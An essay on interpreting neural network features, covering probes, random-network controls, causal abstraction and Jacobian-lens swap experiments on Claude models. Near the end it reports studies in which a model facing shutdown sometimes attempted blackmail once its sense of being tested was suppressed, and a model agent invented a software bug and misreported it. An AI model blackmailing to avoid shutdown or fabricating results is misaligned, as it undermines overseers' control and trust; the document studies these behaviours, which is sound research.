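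A probe with enough capacity may also score well by learning to solve the task itself, using activations that merely identify the input. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a part-of-speech probe might memorise that the activations for "walk" go with the label "verb". The activations would then have supplied the word's identity but no information about grammar.

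Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a check that researchers still use. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels followed no rule, they attributed any success to the probe itself. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. In predicting parts of speech, they found that linear probes were about as accurate as more complicated ones but more selective.

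Suppose our mushroom photographs show 50 species, and a probe that sees all 500 activations in a layer predicts poison with 95% accuracy. If the probe can also learn random labels for the species with 90% accuracy, its selectivity is only 5 percentage points. It may have recognised each species and memorised which ones are poisonous. A probe that sees only U couldn't recognise each species, because U has just two values. For Harding, control tasks help to decide which probes are plausible stand-ins for the downstream part of the network, assuming that part doesn't work by memorising.

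Selectivity can mislead, however. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control task, so the best strategy there is to memorise each word's label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe had an accuracy of 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that activations can't encode random labels. If the activations identify each word, they also carry information about any fixed labelling of words. A good score on random labels may therefore reflect the activations as well as the probe.

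More recent controls target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an intervention using activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Interventions using activations from earlier steps succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the step. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same step. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random success above a random failure, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. The probes must have detected more than the step, though this doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

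### Readable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels, so they avoid one of these problems, but the names that people or programs give their entries can seem to fit even when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on copies of these models with weights replaced by random numbers, and on the models before any training.

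Heap and colleagues sampled 100 entries from each autoencoder. Another language model wrote an explanation of what each entry responded to, based on passages that activated it. The model then used the explanation to judge whether the words marked in further passages were ones that activated the entry. Accurate judgments gave the entry a high interpretability score. In many cases, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones, particularly among the larger models. For comparison, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and scores fell to about the level of guessing.

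One possible explanation is that text itself consists of many rare features, and random weights preserve this structure. Suppose a list of activations *h* equals D*z*, where *z* records which features are present and D contains a direction for each. If a layer multiplies *h* by a matrix of random weights W, the result is WD*z*. The same features are present, but each has a new direction that an autoencoder can look for. Heap and colleagues found some support for this in small artificial examples, but also signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were.

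In random networks, features tended to respond to one word or a few words, whatever the layer. In trained networks, the features of later layers responded to a wider range of words, which may mean that they were more abstract. Heap and colleagues claim that high average scores don't show that autoencoders have found anything of interest in trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing. They also mention research on chess in which autoencoders extracted meaningful structure much more successfully from trained networks than from random ones.

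An entry that responds to "mushroom" in a random network carries information about the word, so the explanation may be true. But the network predicts text very badly, so there is no successful performance for the information to explain. Nor has the network had any training that could have given the entry a function. A feature can thus be readable and meet the criterion of information without meeting the criterion of use. A good name for a feature is therefore little evidence of representation in the strict sense.

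### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that interventions can be just as permissive as probes, even though interventions test what the network does with its activations. To carry out an interchange intervention on a rotated space, researchers first turn the activations into new variables, using a function that Sutter and colleagues call an alignment map. They then swap some of these variables and apply the reverse function to get activations again. A rotation is a simple alignment map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the map can be.

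They prove that, without such a limit, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, given some fairly weak assumptions. Two of these do most of the work. The first is that different inputs never produce the same activations in a layer, so the activations always identify the input. The second is that for every possible output there are some activations that produce it. A complicated enough map can therefore recover the input, use it to work out what the algorithm would do after a swap, and choose activations that make the network give that answer. (The others are that the inputs are countable and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm.)

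This resembles an old argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle claimed that on a naive definition of computation, almost any physical system performs almost any computation, because we can always invent a mapping between the two. Other philosophers tried to avoid this conclusion by requiring the mapping to preserve the system's causal structure. The theorem suggests that this requirement isn't enough.

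A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. For the puzzle about pairs, non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with a network with random weights in more than 80% of swaps. They then used sentences such as "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave a book to", where the next word should be "Ann". The algorithm records the order of the names and uses it to choose one. The language models they tested with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned to do this, but those with 31 million or 70 million didn't.

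| Models | Can they complete the sentences? | Agreement with the algorithm, using a non-linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, all sizes | no | perfect |
| Fully trained, 31 and 70 million parameters | no | high, but lower than with random weights |
| Fully trained, 160 and 410 million parameters | yes | near-perfect |

If a network passes a test before it has learned anything, the test can't show what it has learned. Here the map must be supplying much of the computation. Linear maps gave more reassuring results. With the largest model, they came close to perfect agreement only after full training, and their agreement rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

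### Simpler maps and new inputs

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps. This restriction has some independent support, because each unit in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of the activations, so it can easily use a property that lies in one direction. A linear map is also much less able to compute the property itself. But networks may encode some properties in other ways, which a linear test will miss. For example, small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols can store a symbol's position in the size of its contribution to the activations rather than its direction.

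It is unclear how common such cases are. Sutter and colleagues cite what they consider strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues reply that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that non-linearly encodes a variable with a causal role, although some properties take up several dimensions. We may overlook real representations if we allow only linear maps, but we will find representations everywhere if we allow any map. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to balance these risks, and that we need an independent account of how networks encode information.

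Geiger and colleagues propose a different test. They are willing to accept even unrestricted maps as a minimal definition of implementing an algorithm, but deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with inputs that nobody used to find the map. Suppose a child has solved the puzzle with shapes and faces, and we think she does it by comparing two judgments of sameness. She should then be able to solve it with arrows too, as long as she can tell up from down. If she can tell up from down but can't solve it, we were wrong about what she had learned.

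A similar approach has worked with language models. Geiger and colleagues describe research in which a model had to determine whether a price lay between two others. The researchers used linear maps to locate the relevant variables, and could then predict how well the model would do when the prices were in an unfamiliar currency, such as Turkish lira. The model tended to succeed when its activations for the new input matched the pattern they had already found. A map that had only memorised the original inputs would not have helped them make these predictions.

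This also gives a reason to prefer simple maps without assuming that all encoding is linear. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as "extreme overfitting", and their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learit from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. However, their trained maps succeeded on inputs outside the training set, even for random networks. Geiger and colleagues say the maps were strikingly hard to learn, but this was true of only one of the algorithms for the puzzle, for which agreement stayed at about 50%. The test inputs therefore have to differ in kind from the training inputs, in a way that a memorised or artificial solution would be unlikely to handle, as lira differ from dollars.

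Even if we can predict the network's outputs, we may not know how it reaches them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require the intermediate steps of an explanation to match the network's activations layer by layer. That is a sensible aim, but we need a way of comparing steps with activations to decide whether they match, so we again have to decide which maps to allow.

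In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to test whether two networks work in the same way without choosing an algorithm. First they change parts of each network that don't matter for the task, to produce variants that should still use the same method. Then they check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If they can't detect a difference in resemblance, the two networks get a score near 1.

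To check this, they built networks that tested whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four methods sorted the list first and two counted the numbers. Networks using different sorting methods scored an average of 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with networks that counted, even though every network was at least 96% accurate. The test can therefore separate networks that behave almost identically. It measures resemblance after a linear transformation, so it too relies on allowing only simple maps. It also can't show what either network represents, since two mushroom networks with a score of 1 might both represent poison or both represent red caps.

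### The thermostat passes

When a feature passes all three tests with reasonable controls, we learn that the network's successes depend on information the feature carries, and that correcting the feature removes some of the network's failures. Neither a probe nor a good name for the feature can show this. A rusty nail doesn't meet this standard, because it doesn't use the rust for anything. The result is also useful to engineers, who could repair all 50 of the mushroom network's mistakes by changing one activation.

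But an ordinary thermostat also meets this standard. The bend in its metal strip carries information about the room's temperature. If we hold the strip halfway between on and off, the furnace no longer responds to the cold. If a candle under the strip keeps the furnace off in a freezing room, bending the strip back turns the furnace on. Ramsey could say much the same about a gun's firing pin and conclude that the tests identify useful receptors rather than representations.

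Harding could reply that her tests were not meant to settle this. She specifies the task in advance, so her tests don't determine where a task comes from or whether a system needs a history of selection to have one. The network that got its weights by chance would pass just as the trained one does, so someone who accepts a historical theory of content would also have to examine how a network got its weights.

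The tests also don't require a representation to affect anything except the output that the researcher is scoring. U passes them by triggering that output. To find out whether U could also serve as a premise, we would have to make it indicate poison while varying the network's other states, such as whether it has been asked for a mushroom to eat or one to kill rats.

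## Evidence that network features serve as premises

If changing a feature has different effects depending on what other information is available to the network, the feature combines with other states and does not just trigger a response. If the new answers are also the ones that should follow from the feature's content, the effects are consistent with the feature serving as a premise.

Suppose researchers find a feature in a language model that they label "France" and replace it with one that they label "China". Then they ask three questions about France. The answers should depend on what the replacement does:

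| What the replacement does | Capital of France? | Language of France? | Continent of France? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes which country the model draws conclusions about | Beijing | Chinese | Asia |
| Makes the word "China" more likely | China | China | China |
| Disrupts the model's processing | no pattern | no pattern | no pattern |

Only the first row would be evidence that the feature serves as a premise. Testing one question isn't enough, because a feature that merely made "Beijing" more likely would also produce the right answer about the capital. The replacement should also leave the answers to unrelated questions unchanged, such as how many legs a spider has.

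### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. Given the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised that "Austin" follows this phrase.

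The researchers built a more readable substitute for part of the model, with 30 million features, and traced which features activated which others. They sorted the important features into groups with labels such as "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". The substitute only approximates the model, so they then tested the groups in the model itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" group weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model no longer answered with a capital. One group therefore seems to supply the place and another seems to supply the kind of answer.

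Next they looked for features to replace the "Texas" group. They ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group that they labelled "California". When they went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the "Texas" group and activated the "California" group, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence of combination, because the answer depends on both the state and the request for a capital. It is weaker evidence of fit, because the question was always about a capital. The "California" features came from a run that ended in "Sacramento", so they may have encoded part of that answer. This explanation would be much less plausible if the same features also changed the model's answer about the state's largest city.

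Lindsey and colleagues found that the model uses both two-step reasoning and a memorised shortcut in this example. The shortcut isn't evidence against the "Texas" features serving as premises, since a person can also work out an answer that she half remembers. But we can't infer from a correct answer that the model used those features to reach it. The example was also selected from the method's successes. The researchers estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

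### Features that track inputs and features that affect outputs

A feature's name often reflects only what activates it. Joshi and colleagues point out that a good description of what activates a feature predicts when it will be active in new text, but doesn't confirm that the feature plays a matching causal role. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) therefore separate features that track inputs from features that affect outputs.

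An input feature has circumstances of application without matching consequences. For example, a feature might be active whenever a text mentions a poisonous mushroom, but only make the model use more commas. That effect doesn't follow from a mushroom's being poisonous. Researchers who called the feature "poison" would correctly describe when it is active, but they would be wrong to expect the model to warn anybody when it was.

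Output features can have the opposite defect. A feature that makes "Austin" more likely has an obvious consequence, but it might be active because the question is about Texas or because it is about a man called Austin. Such a feature is a trigger, because it need not lead to anything except the model producing the word.

To serve as a premise, a feature must respond to a category and affect the output in a way that fits that same category. The "Texas" features come closer to this than either of the imaginary features. They become active when the text mentions a city in Texas, and they help to produce an answer that is right for Texas.

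### Finding what a model is disposed to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report a much larger set of experiments, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began on the output side, by looking for internal states that dispose a model to say a particular word, either at once or later in the text. Their method, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

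1. Take the activations *h* at one layer and one position in a text.
2. Calculate how a tiny change in *h* would change the activations of the final layer, at that position and at all later ones. The resulting table of rates of change is called a Jacobian.
3. Average these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts, to get a single table J for the layer.
4. Combine J with the numbers *w* that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for each word.

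For any word in the model's vocabulary, this gives a direction

*v* = *w*J

Moving an activation further along *v* makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider". The averaging is meant to remove directions that lead to "spider" in only one text. What remains should be a general disposition to output "spider" when the context calls for it, which is what the researchers mean by "verbalizable".

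The J-space is the set of activations that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25 at a time, can make up. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. The directions are fairly safe from the worry that a flexible enough alignment map can itself perform the computation attributed to the network, because J is a single linear map for each layer and nobody adjusted it to make the later experiments succeed.

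However, the method is biased because it selects directions for their effect on the model's output. It would be unsurprising if raising the "spider" direction made the model output "spider", and a mere trigger for the word would have the same effect. The test is whether raising the direction also changes the output when the answer is some other word.

### Eight legs or six

Sonnet 4.5 correctly continues "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but in the middle layers it ranks high among the words the Jacobian lens picks out. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered "6".

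To make the exchange, they put the two directions side by side in a table V and calculated how far the activations extend along each, which gives a pair of coordinates *c*. Then they swapped the two coordinates:

*c* = V⁺*h*

*h*′ = *h* + V(σ(*c*) − *c*)

V⁺ reads off the coordinates, and σ swaps them. An activation with coordinates of 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant" ends up with 1 for "spider" and 5 for "ant". The part of the activation at right angles to both directions stays the same.

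The researchers repeated the test on 50 prompts that each required an unstated intermediate step. The answer that fitted the replacement became the top answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Random damage would hardly ever produce the right answer for the new animal or country, so these rates are impressive even though many swaps failed.

Swaps of the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, so the model seems to have used "spider" before it had worked out "8". This is evidence against the possibility that the "ant" direction contained a little of "6". If it had, swapping the intermediate step would have been a weak way of swapping the answer, and both kinds of swap should have worked at the same depth.

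Another possibility is that any representation of a spider would do, and that the J-space has no special role. To check this, the researchers found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the Jacobian lens. They averaged the activations from many prompts that implied the concept in different ways, and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split the result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder outside it. Over 90 prompts, the swaps had these results:

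| What the researchers swapped | New answer came first |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 60% |
| Part of the independent direction inside the J-space | 61% |
| Remainder outside the J-space | 28% |
| The same remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The part inside the J-space typically made up only 10 to 15% of the independent direction's variance, but it produced most of the effect. The remainder seems to have acted mainly by changing the J-space later in the computation. This would be hard to explain if the swaps succeeded only because they disturbed the model.

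### One swap, many questions

The spider experiment changes one conclusion at a time. Gurnee and colleagues also tried the test with France and China. They made the same swap whether the prompt asked for the capital, language or continent of France, and each time the model gave the correct answer for China.

The full experiment covered four kinds of concept (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions about each and 12 swaps for each question. The answer that fitted the swap came first in 76 of the 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53%. The swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words.

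This is the most direct evidence so far of fit, but success depended heavily on the kind of concept. The evidence is good for countries and poor for numbers, so the 40% average understates the first and overstates the second. If successes were spread evenly at that rate and each question were independent, a swap would get all four answers right only about 3% of the time (0.4⁴). A state that supported one conclusion and none of the others would look more like a trigger than a premise. Because the results for countries and numbers differ so much, we shouldn't average them into a claim about features in general.

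Swaps also tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of "four" may not match the direction for the word "four". In the second case, the model might still have a premise about the number that the swap didn't change.

In another example, the researchers showed the model a series of past choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and instructed it to consider whether to repeat its last choice or switch. At the end of the prompt, the lens picked out words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. Exchanging the directions for these words reversed the model's choice in both cases.

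"Switch" should combine with the last choice, leading to B after A and to A after B. But every history in this example ended in A, so "switch" and "choose B" gave the same answer. The words that the lens picked out favour "switch". A series that ended in B would distinguish the two, because always pushing towards B would then produce the wrong choice.

### A language the model reports and a language it writes

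Some features satisfy the standard in one task and fail it in another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages that the text never named, and swapped the direction for the language's name with that of another language. For a Spanish passage and a swap to "French", the results were:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
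| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Does the passage change language partway? (It has a French sentence in it) | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar for the eight passages tested. In the first four tasks, one change led to four different answers, each fitting "French". This reaches the grade of fit, at least for questions about the language.

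In the last two tasks, the swap had almost no effect, even though "Spanish" was present in the J-space about as often as in the others. The same feature therefore affected the model's output when it had to answer a question about the language, but had little effect when it only had to continue the text. If the model had one belief about which language it was reading, we'd expect the swap to make it continue in French.

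A better explanation is that the model keeps more than one record of the language and uses different records for different tasks. Similarly, the brain of Stich's linguist stores rules of grammar that guide her speech but play no part in her reasoning. Whatever keeps the model writing in Spanish may also guide its output without playing a part in its reasoning.

An experiment on line length offers an even closer comparison. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with short lines, it starts new lines in about the right place, so something in it must keep track of how many characters a line contains. But no number appears in the J-space then, and swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties doesn't affect where the lines end. When someone asks for the count, numbers do appear. In one example, the swap changed the model's answer from "46" to "65". When the model was asked for the first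 letter of the count, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S".

The pattern was the same in all 11 passages. The count seems to have one narrow use at first and to become available for other conclusions when a question requires it. Stich's linguist can't use her rules of grammar this way. The experiment also gives researchers a reason to specify which state they mean when they ask whether a model represents line length, since the answer may differ between the state used to break lines and the one used to answer the question.

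If the J-space holds the states that serve as premises, emptying it should harm reasoning more than routine tasks. The researchers removed the ten strongest directions at each position, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero, while the model could still judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read its intermediate results from the text. On its own, this is evidence that the directions matter to reasoning, but it doesn't show that any one of them supports a fitting conclusion.

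### Word association

Anthropic invited several outside experts to respond to the study, and published their responses together as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inside of language models, proposes a rival explanation of the swaps. In a model's activation space, the direction for "Paris" may be roughly the sum of two others:

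Paris ≈ France + capital city

Suppose the model has to name the capital of the country that makes champagne. "Champagne" might activate a general direction for French things, and "capital" might activate one for capitals. Their sum would point to "Paris". The model would answer correctly without identifying France and then working out its capital.

This explanation also predicts the varied answers in the France and China experiment. If a swap replaces Frenchness with Chineseness, adding "capital" gives "Beijing" and adding "language" gives "Chinese". Several fitting answers are therefore not enough to show that one state serves as a premise for another.

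This could be association and still be inference. Sellars thought that an animal could infer fire from smoke by association, and adding a country to a relation to get a city is at least a form of combination. The premise account faces a difficulty because the representations of France and Paris would share a component. Researchers who swapped that component would be directly changing part of the conclusion, rather than something the conclusion depends on.

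Nanda doubts that this is what happens in Claude. If "France" and "Paris" both worked through Frenchness, swapping either should have been about equally effective, but in the middle layers swapping the intermediate step was more effective. He and two colleagues also repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model whose weights are public. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, as we'd expect from word association. He suspects that Qwen could answer only easy questions, about pairs such as France and Paris.

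Arithmetic is harder to explain as word association. Opus 4.5 correctly completes "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, and 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the lens's ranking in that order through successive layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that changing these values affected the result at the same depths. It's difficult to see how 42 could be the sum of a direction for 21 and a general direction for doubling, unless the model had something close to a procedure for doubling.

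Poetry may also be a hard case. Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet with "the coming fight", but when the researchers replaced the planned word "fight" with "light" before the model reached the end of the line, it wrote "the morning light". The planned rhyme influenced the choice of an earlier word to fit it. Lindsey and colleagues had found similar plans in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though only in about half the poems they examined.

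But neither the arithmetic nor the poetry result replicated on Qwen. Nanda says his team may have made a mistake, or Qwen may be less capable. He still finds the main claim persuasive, partly because he can't think of a good alternative explanation for the choice between A and B. His replication of the verbal report experiment found a weak positive effect, and his experiments with other languages succeeded. For now, though, the evidence against word association comes almost entirely from Anthropic's research on its own Claude models.

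Some evidence that models combine facts comes from their behaviour alone. Redwood Research tested models on questions that require combining two facts, without letting them write out their reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro got 46% right and Claude Opus 4 got 17%. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler, the scores rose to 60% and 31%. The numbers carry no information about the answer, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. An improvement this large would be surprising if the models had memorised each answer. The results don't identify which internal states the models combined, and the models often failed to combine the facts.

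### A common stock of premises?

In another commentary in Dehaene and colleagues, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors accept that some of Claude's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, but they are less sure that these representations belong to a single system. As an illustration, rather than a likely account of Claude, they suggest that one set might be available for arithmetic and another for creative writing, each through its own mechanisms.

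The Jacobian lens selects directions with large effects on future words, so we should expect these directions to be unusually influential, even if they have little else in common.

Stich requires a belief to be able to combine with almost any other. If a model used separate states for different kinds of task, a state might support every conclusion the model could draw in one kind of task but be unavailable for others. The swaps test four questions about each country. They would be better evidence that the model uses the same states across tasks if the same swap also changed its answer to an arithmetic problem about France's population and its choice of rhyme in a poem about the French.

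### Words and the claims they belong to

The premise is that the state containing Dallas is Texas. "Texas" alone is not a premise, because it isn't true or false. Even if every swap succeeded, the results would show only that "Texas" makes the right contribution to conclusions, as a word contributes to a sentence.

Gurnee and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. A list of active words such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them. The same list could come from a model that represented spiders as having eight legs or from one that had just read about eight spiders with injured legs. Evans's condition concerns these connections, since it requires that someone who can think that one thing is F can also think that another thing is F.

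An activation's position in the text might supply some of the missing structure. Nanda gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Earlier research suggests that a model retrieves much of what it has stored about Jordan, including "basketball" and "Chicago", at the word "Jordan", before it processes the words that determine which fact is relevant. The position would then show whom the information is about, much as a circle's position on a road map shows which city its size describes.

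To test whether a network's state is about one thing rather than another, researchers could use a prompt about two people, such as "Anna is a doctor and Ben is a lawyer". If they swapped the features for "doctor" and "lawyer" at Anna's name only, the model should draw new conclusions about Anna and the same ones as before about Ben. In the experiment on France and China, researchers made the swap at every position, so the results couldn't distinguish a changed claim about one thing from a general shift of topic. This gap seems more important than the failed swaps, because a state has to be about a particular thing to serve as a premise about it.

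### Edited facts

Swaps also last only as long as researchers keep making them, so the model's answers about spiders will return to normal on the next run. Engineers can try to make a lasting change by editing the weights that store a fact. Barez and colleagues list such knowledge editing among the ways research on models' internals could support safety.

The same standard for a premise applies to edited facts. Suppose engineers edit a model so that it gives Dallas as the capital of Texas. If it still gives Austin as the place where the Texas legislature meets, the edit has changed little beyond one response. If it now gives Dallas for the legislature too, and a Dallas airport for a visitor flying to the state capital, the edited fact has some of the consequences it should have.

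Even these answers might come from an edit that made "Dallas" more likely after any mention of Texas. The engineers would also need to ask questions whose answers should not change. The model should still answer that Houston is the largest city in Texas and that Austin is a city in Texas. A shallow edit could change too few answers or too many. Unlike the swaps, a successful edit would concern the whole claim that Dallas is the capital of Texas, not only one word in it.

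### Reasons and challenges

If a state serves as a reason, removing it should weaken the conclusions that rest on it and leave alone those that have other support. We can read an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues in this way. They placed Sonnet 4.5 in an invented situation as an assistant with access to a company's email, where it could discover that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. The lens picked out words such as "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers let the model reason in writing, in 71% of runs it stated that the situation was a test. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs.

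They then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words. The model identified the test in only 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the other runs, it refused on ethical grounds. Someone who had two reasons not to blackmail anyone and lost one of them would behave in roughly the same way.

But Nanda suggests a simpler explanation. The model wrote its reasoning one word at a time, and each word affected the next. If the intervention only stopped it from writing words such as "test", its reasoning would have changed whether or not it had ever treated the situation as fake. Until someone rules this out, the experiment shows that the intervention affected the model's behavior, but only makes it plausible that a reason was involved. Blocking the words in the output while leaving the internal directions alone would help test this. If blackmail became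 just as common, the directions would not be needed to explain the result.

Another experiment connects what a model would say when questioned with what it does when nobody asks. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks to ask what principles it should be considering, and trained it to give thoughtful answers. They then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model played an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. When asked for a progress summary, the trained model was much more likely to admit the invention. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for words such as "honest" and "ethical" raised the score to 0.22.

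This result would make sense if the reasons the model had learned to give had also come to guide its behaviour. It would also make sense if training had simply made words about honesty more active, making admissions more likely whatever the circumstances. Nanda thinks several theories of how language models work could have led someone to try this training, so he doesn't count the result as much support for this one. The result would favour reasons over a general push towards honesty only if the effect depended on the case. A model that treated honesty as a reason for admitting a fabrication shouldn't confess to fabrications it never made.

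People can give up a conclusion when they see that it is wrong, and Sonnet 4.5 sometimes does something similar. In one test, researchers wrote the beginning of its answer. When they began with a factual error, or with an opinion that plainly didn't suit the person who was supposed to hold it, the model corrected itself or stopped in almost every case. When they began with an option the model had earlier rejected, it argued for that option 88% of the time, even though "BUT" was strongly active in the J-space. These cases are less encouraging, because the activity of "BUT" had no effect on what the model went on to argue.

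When a language model defends a conclusion, its reply may have nothing to do with how it reached that conclusion. In their commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache mention earlier research in which a model added two numbers and then gave an explanation that had little to do with the method it had used. They add that people also invent explanations of their own mental processes. We still ask people for their reasons, and it matters whether they withdraw a claim when the reasons turn out to be bad. Researchers could test a model in the same way. They could swap "spider" for "ant", let it answer "6", ask it why, and then tell it that ants don't spin webs. If it withdrew "6" only because someone had objected, it should withdraw a correct answer just as easily.

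## Whether the concept belongs to the model or to its interpreters

We can learn from a parrot's squawk that something red is nearby, even though the parrot learns nothing from it. Researchers can use a feature in a language model in the same way. If a feature labelled "poison" becomes active while a model is writing a recipe, an engineer who has the concept of poison can infer that something has gone wrong and stop the model. Whether the model also has the concept depends on what the feature leads to inside the model, which would be the same if nobody were observing it.

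Replacing "spider" with "ant" led the model to answer "6" without anyone working out the answer for it, which is evidence that some features do lead to fitting conclusions inside a model. The claims that the model knows what a spider is, or believes that spiders have eight legs, need more support than this result provides.

### Components, concepts and beliefs

Consider three claims about a language model that contains V, the feature that is active when a text mentions a poisonous mushroom:

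1. V represents being poisonous.
2. The model has the concept of poison.
3. The model believes that death caps are poisonous.

Part of a system can represent something that the whole system has no concept of. Some neurons in the visual system fire in response to edges with a particular slant, and on many theories of content they represent those edges. A newborn baby may have such neurons without having the concept of a slanted edge. The neurons don't have the concept either, since a single neuron has no beliefs to combine it with.

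Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a feature that researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet using a sparse autoencoder with 34 million entries. They labelled it "sycophancy" because it was active when the model was being sycophantic. But people can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may correspond to a tendency in the model's behaviour. Chalmers allows that the model might instead have the explicit goal of being sycophantic, but the label doesn't show this.

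A model may also have a concept for which researchers have found no component. The same autoencoder had entries for only just over half of London's boroughs, but this doesn't show that the model had no concept of the others, because a larger autoencoder might have found them. How finely an autoencoder divides features also depends on how researchers set it up, and Williams and colleagues report that they lack a principled way to choose between the divisions. They suggest that different divisions may suit different purposes. That seems reasonable for features, but whether a model has the concept of poison shouldn't depend on the size of the autoencoder. It is safer to look at which conclusions the model can draw about poison, however many features are involved.

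Having a concept doesn't settle what someone believes. A child may know what poison is and have no idea whether ivy is poisonous.

### Poison in the soup

Chalmers calls the search for a model's concepts conceptual interpretability. He argues that we also need propositional interpretability, which would identify the model's attitudes to propositions. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the soup is hot. Someone can believe it, want it to be true, or merely suppose it. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a model, the model may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we knew which proposition a model was representing, we might not know whether it was a belief or a goal.

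Suppose a model that helps people cook has active features labelled "mushroom", "poisonous" and "soup". These labels fit at least three states, which would lead to very different behaviour:

| State of the model | What we would expect it to do |
|---|---|
| It believes there is a poisonous mushroom in the soup | Warn the cook |
| It wants there to be a poisonous mushroom in the soup | Suggest adding one |
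| It supposes there is one, for a detective story | Carry on with the plot |

Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term aim, which would list a model's relevant attitudes as they arise. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, then a judgment with a credence (degree of confidence) of 0.8 that a certain move will win, and then the goal of making that move. No existing method can do this in general, but several can do part of it.

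In 2023 Kenneth Li and others trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes to read the positions of the pieces from its activations. When they changed the activations that indicated a black piece on a certain square to indicate a white one, the network's moves fit the altered board better. The state they changed is about one particular square, so it is more like a claim than the "Texas" features are.

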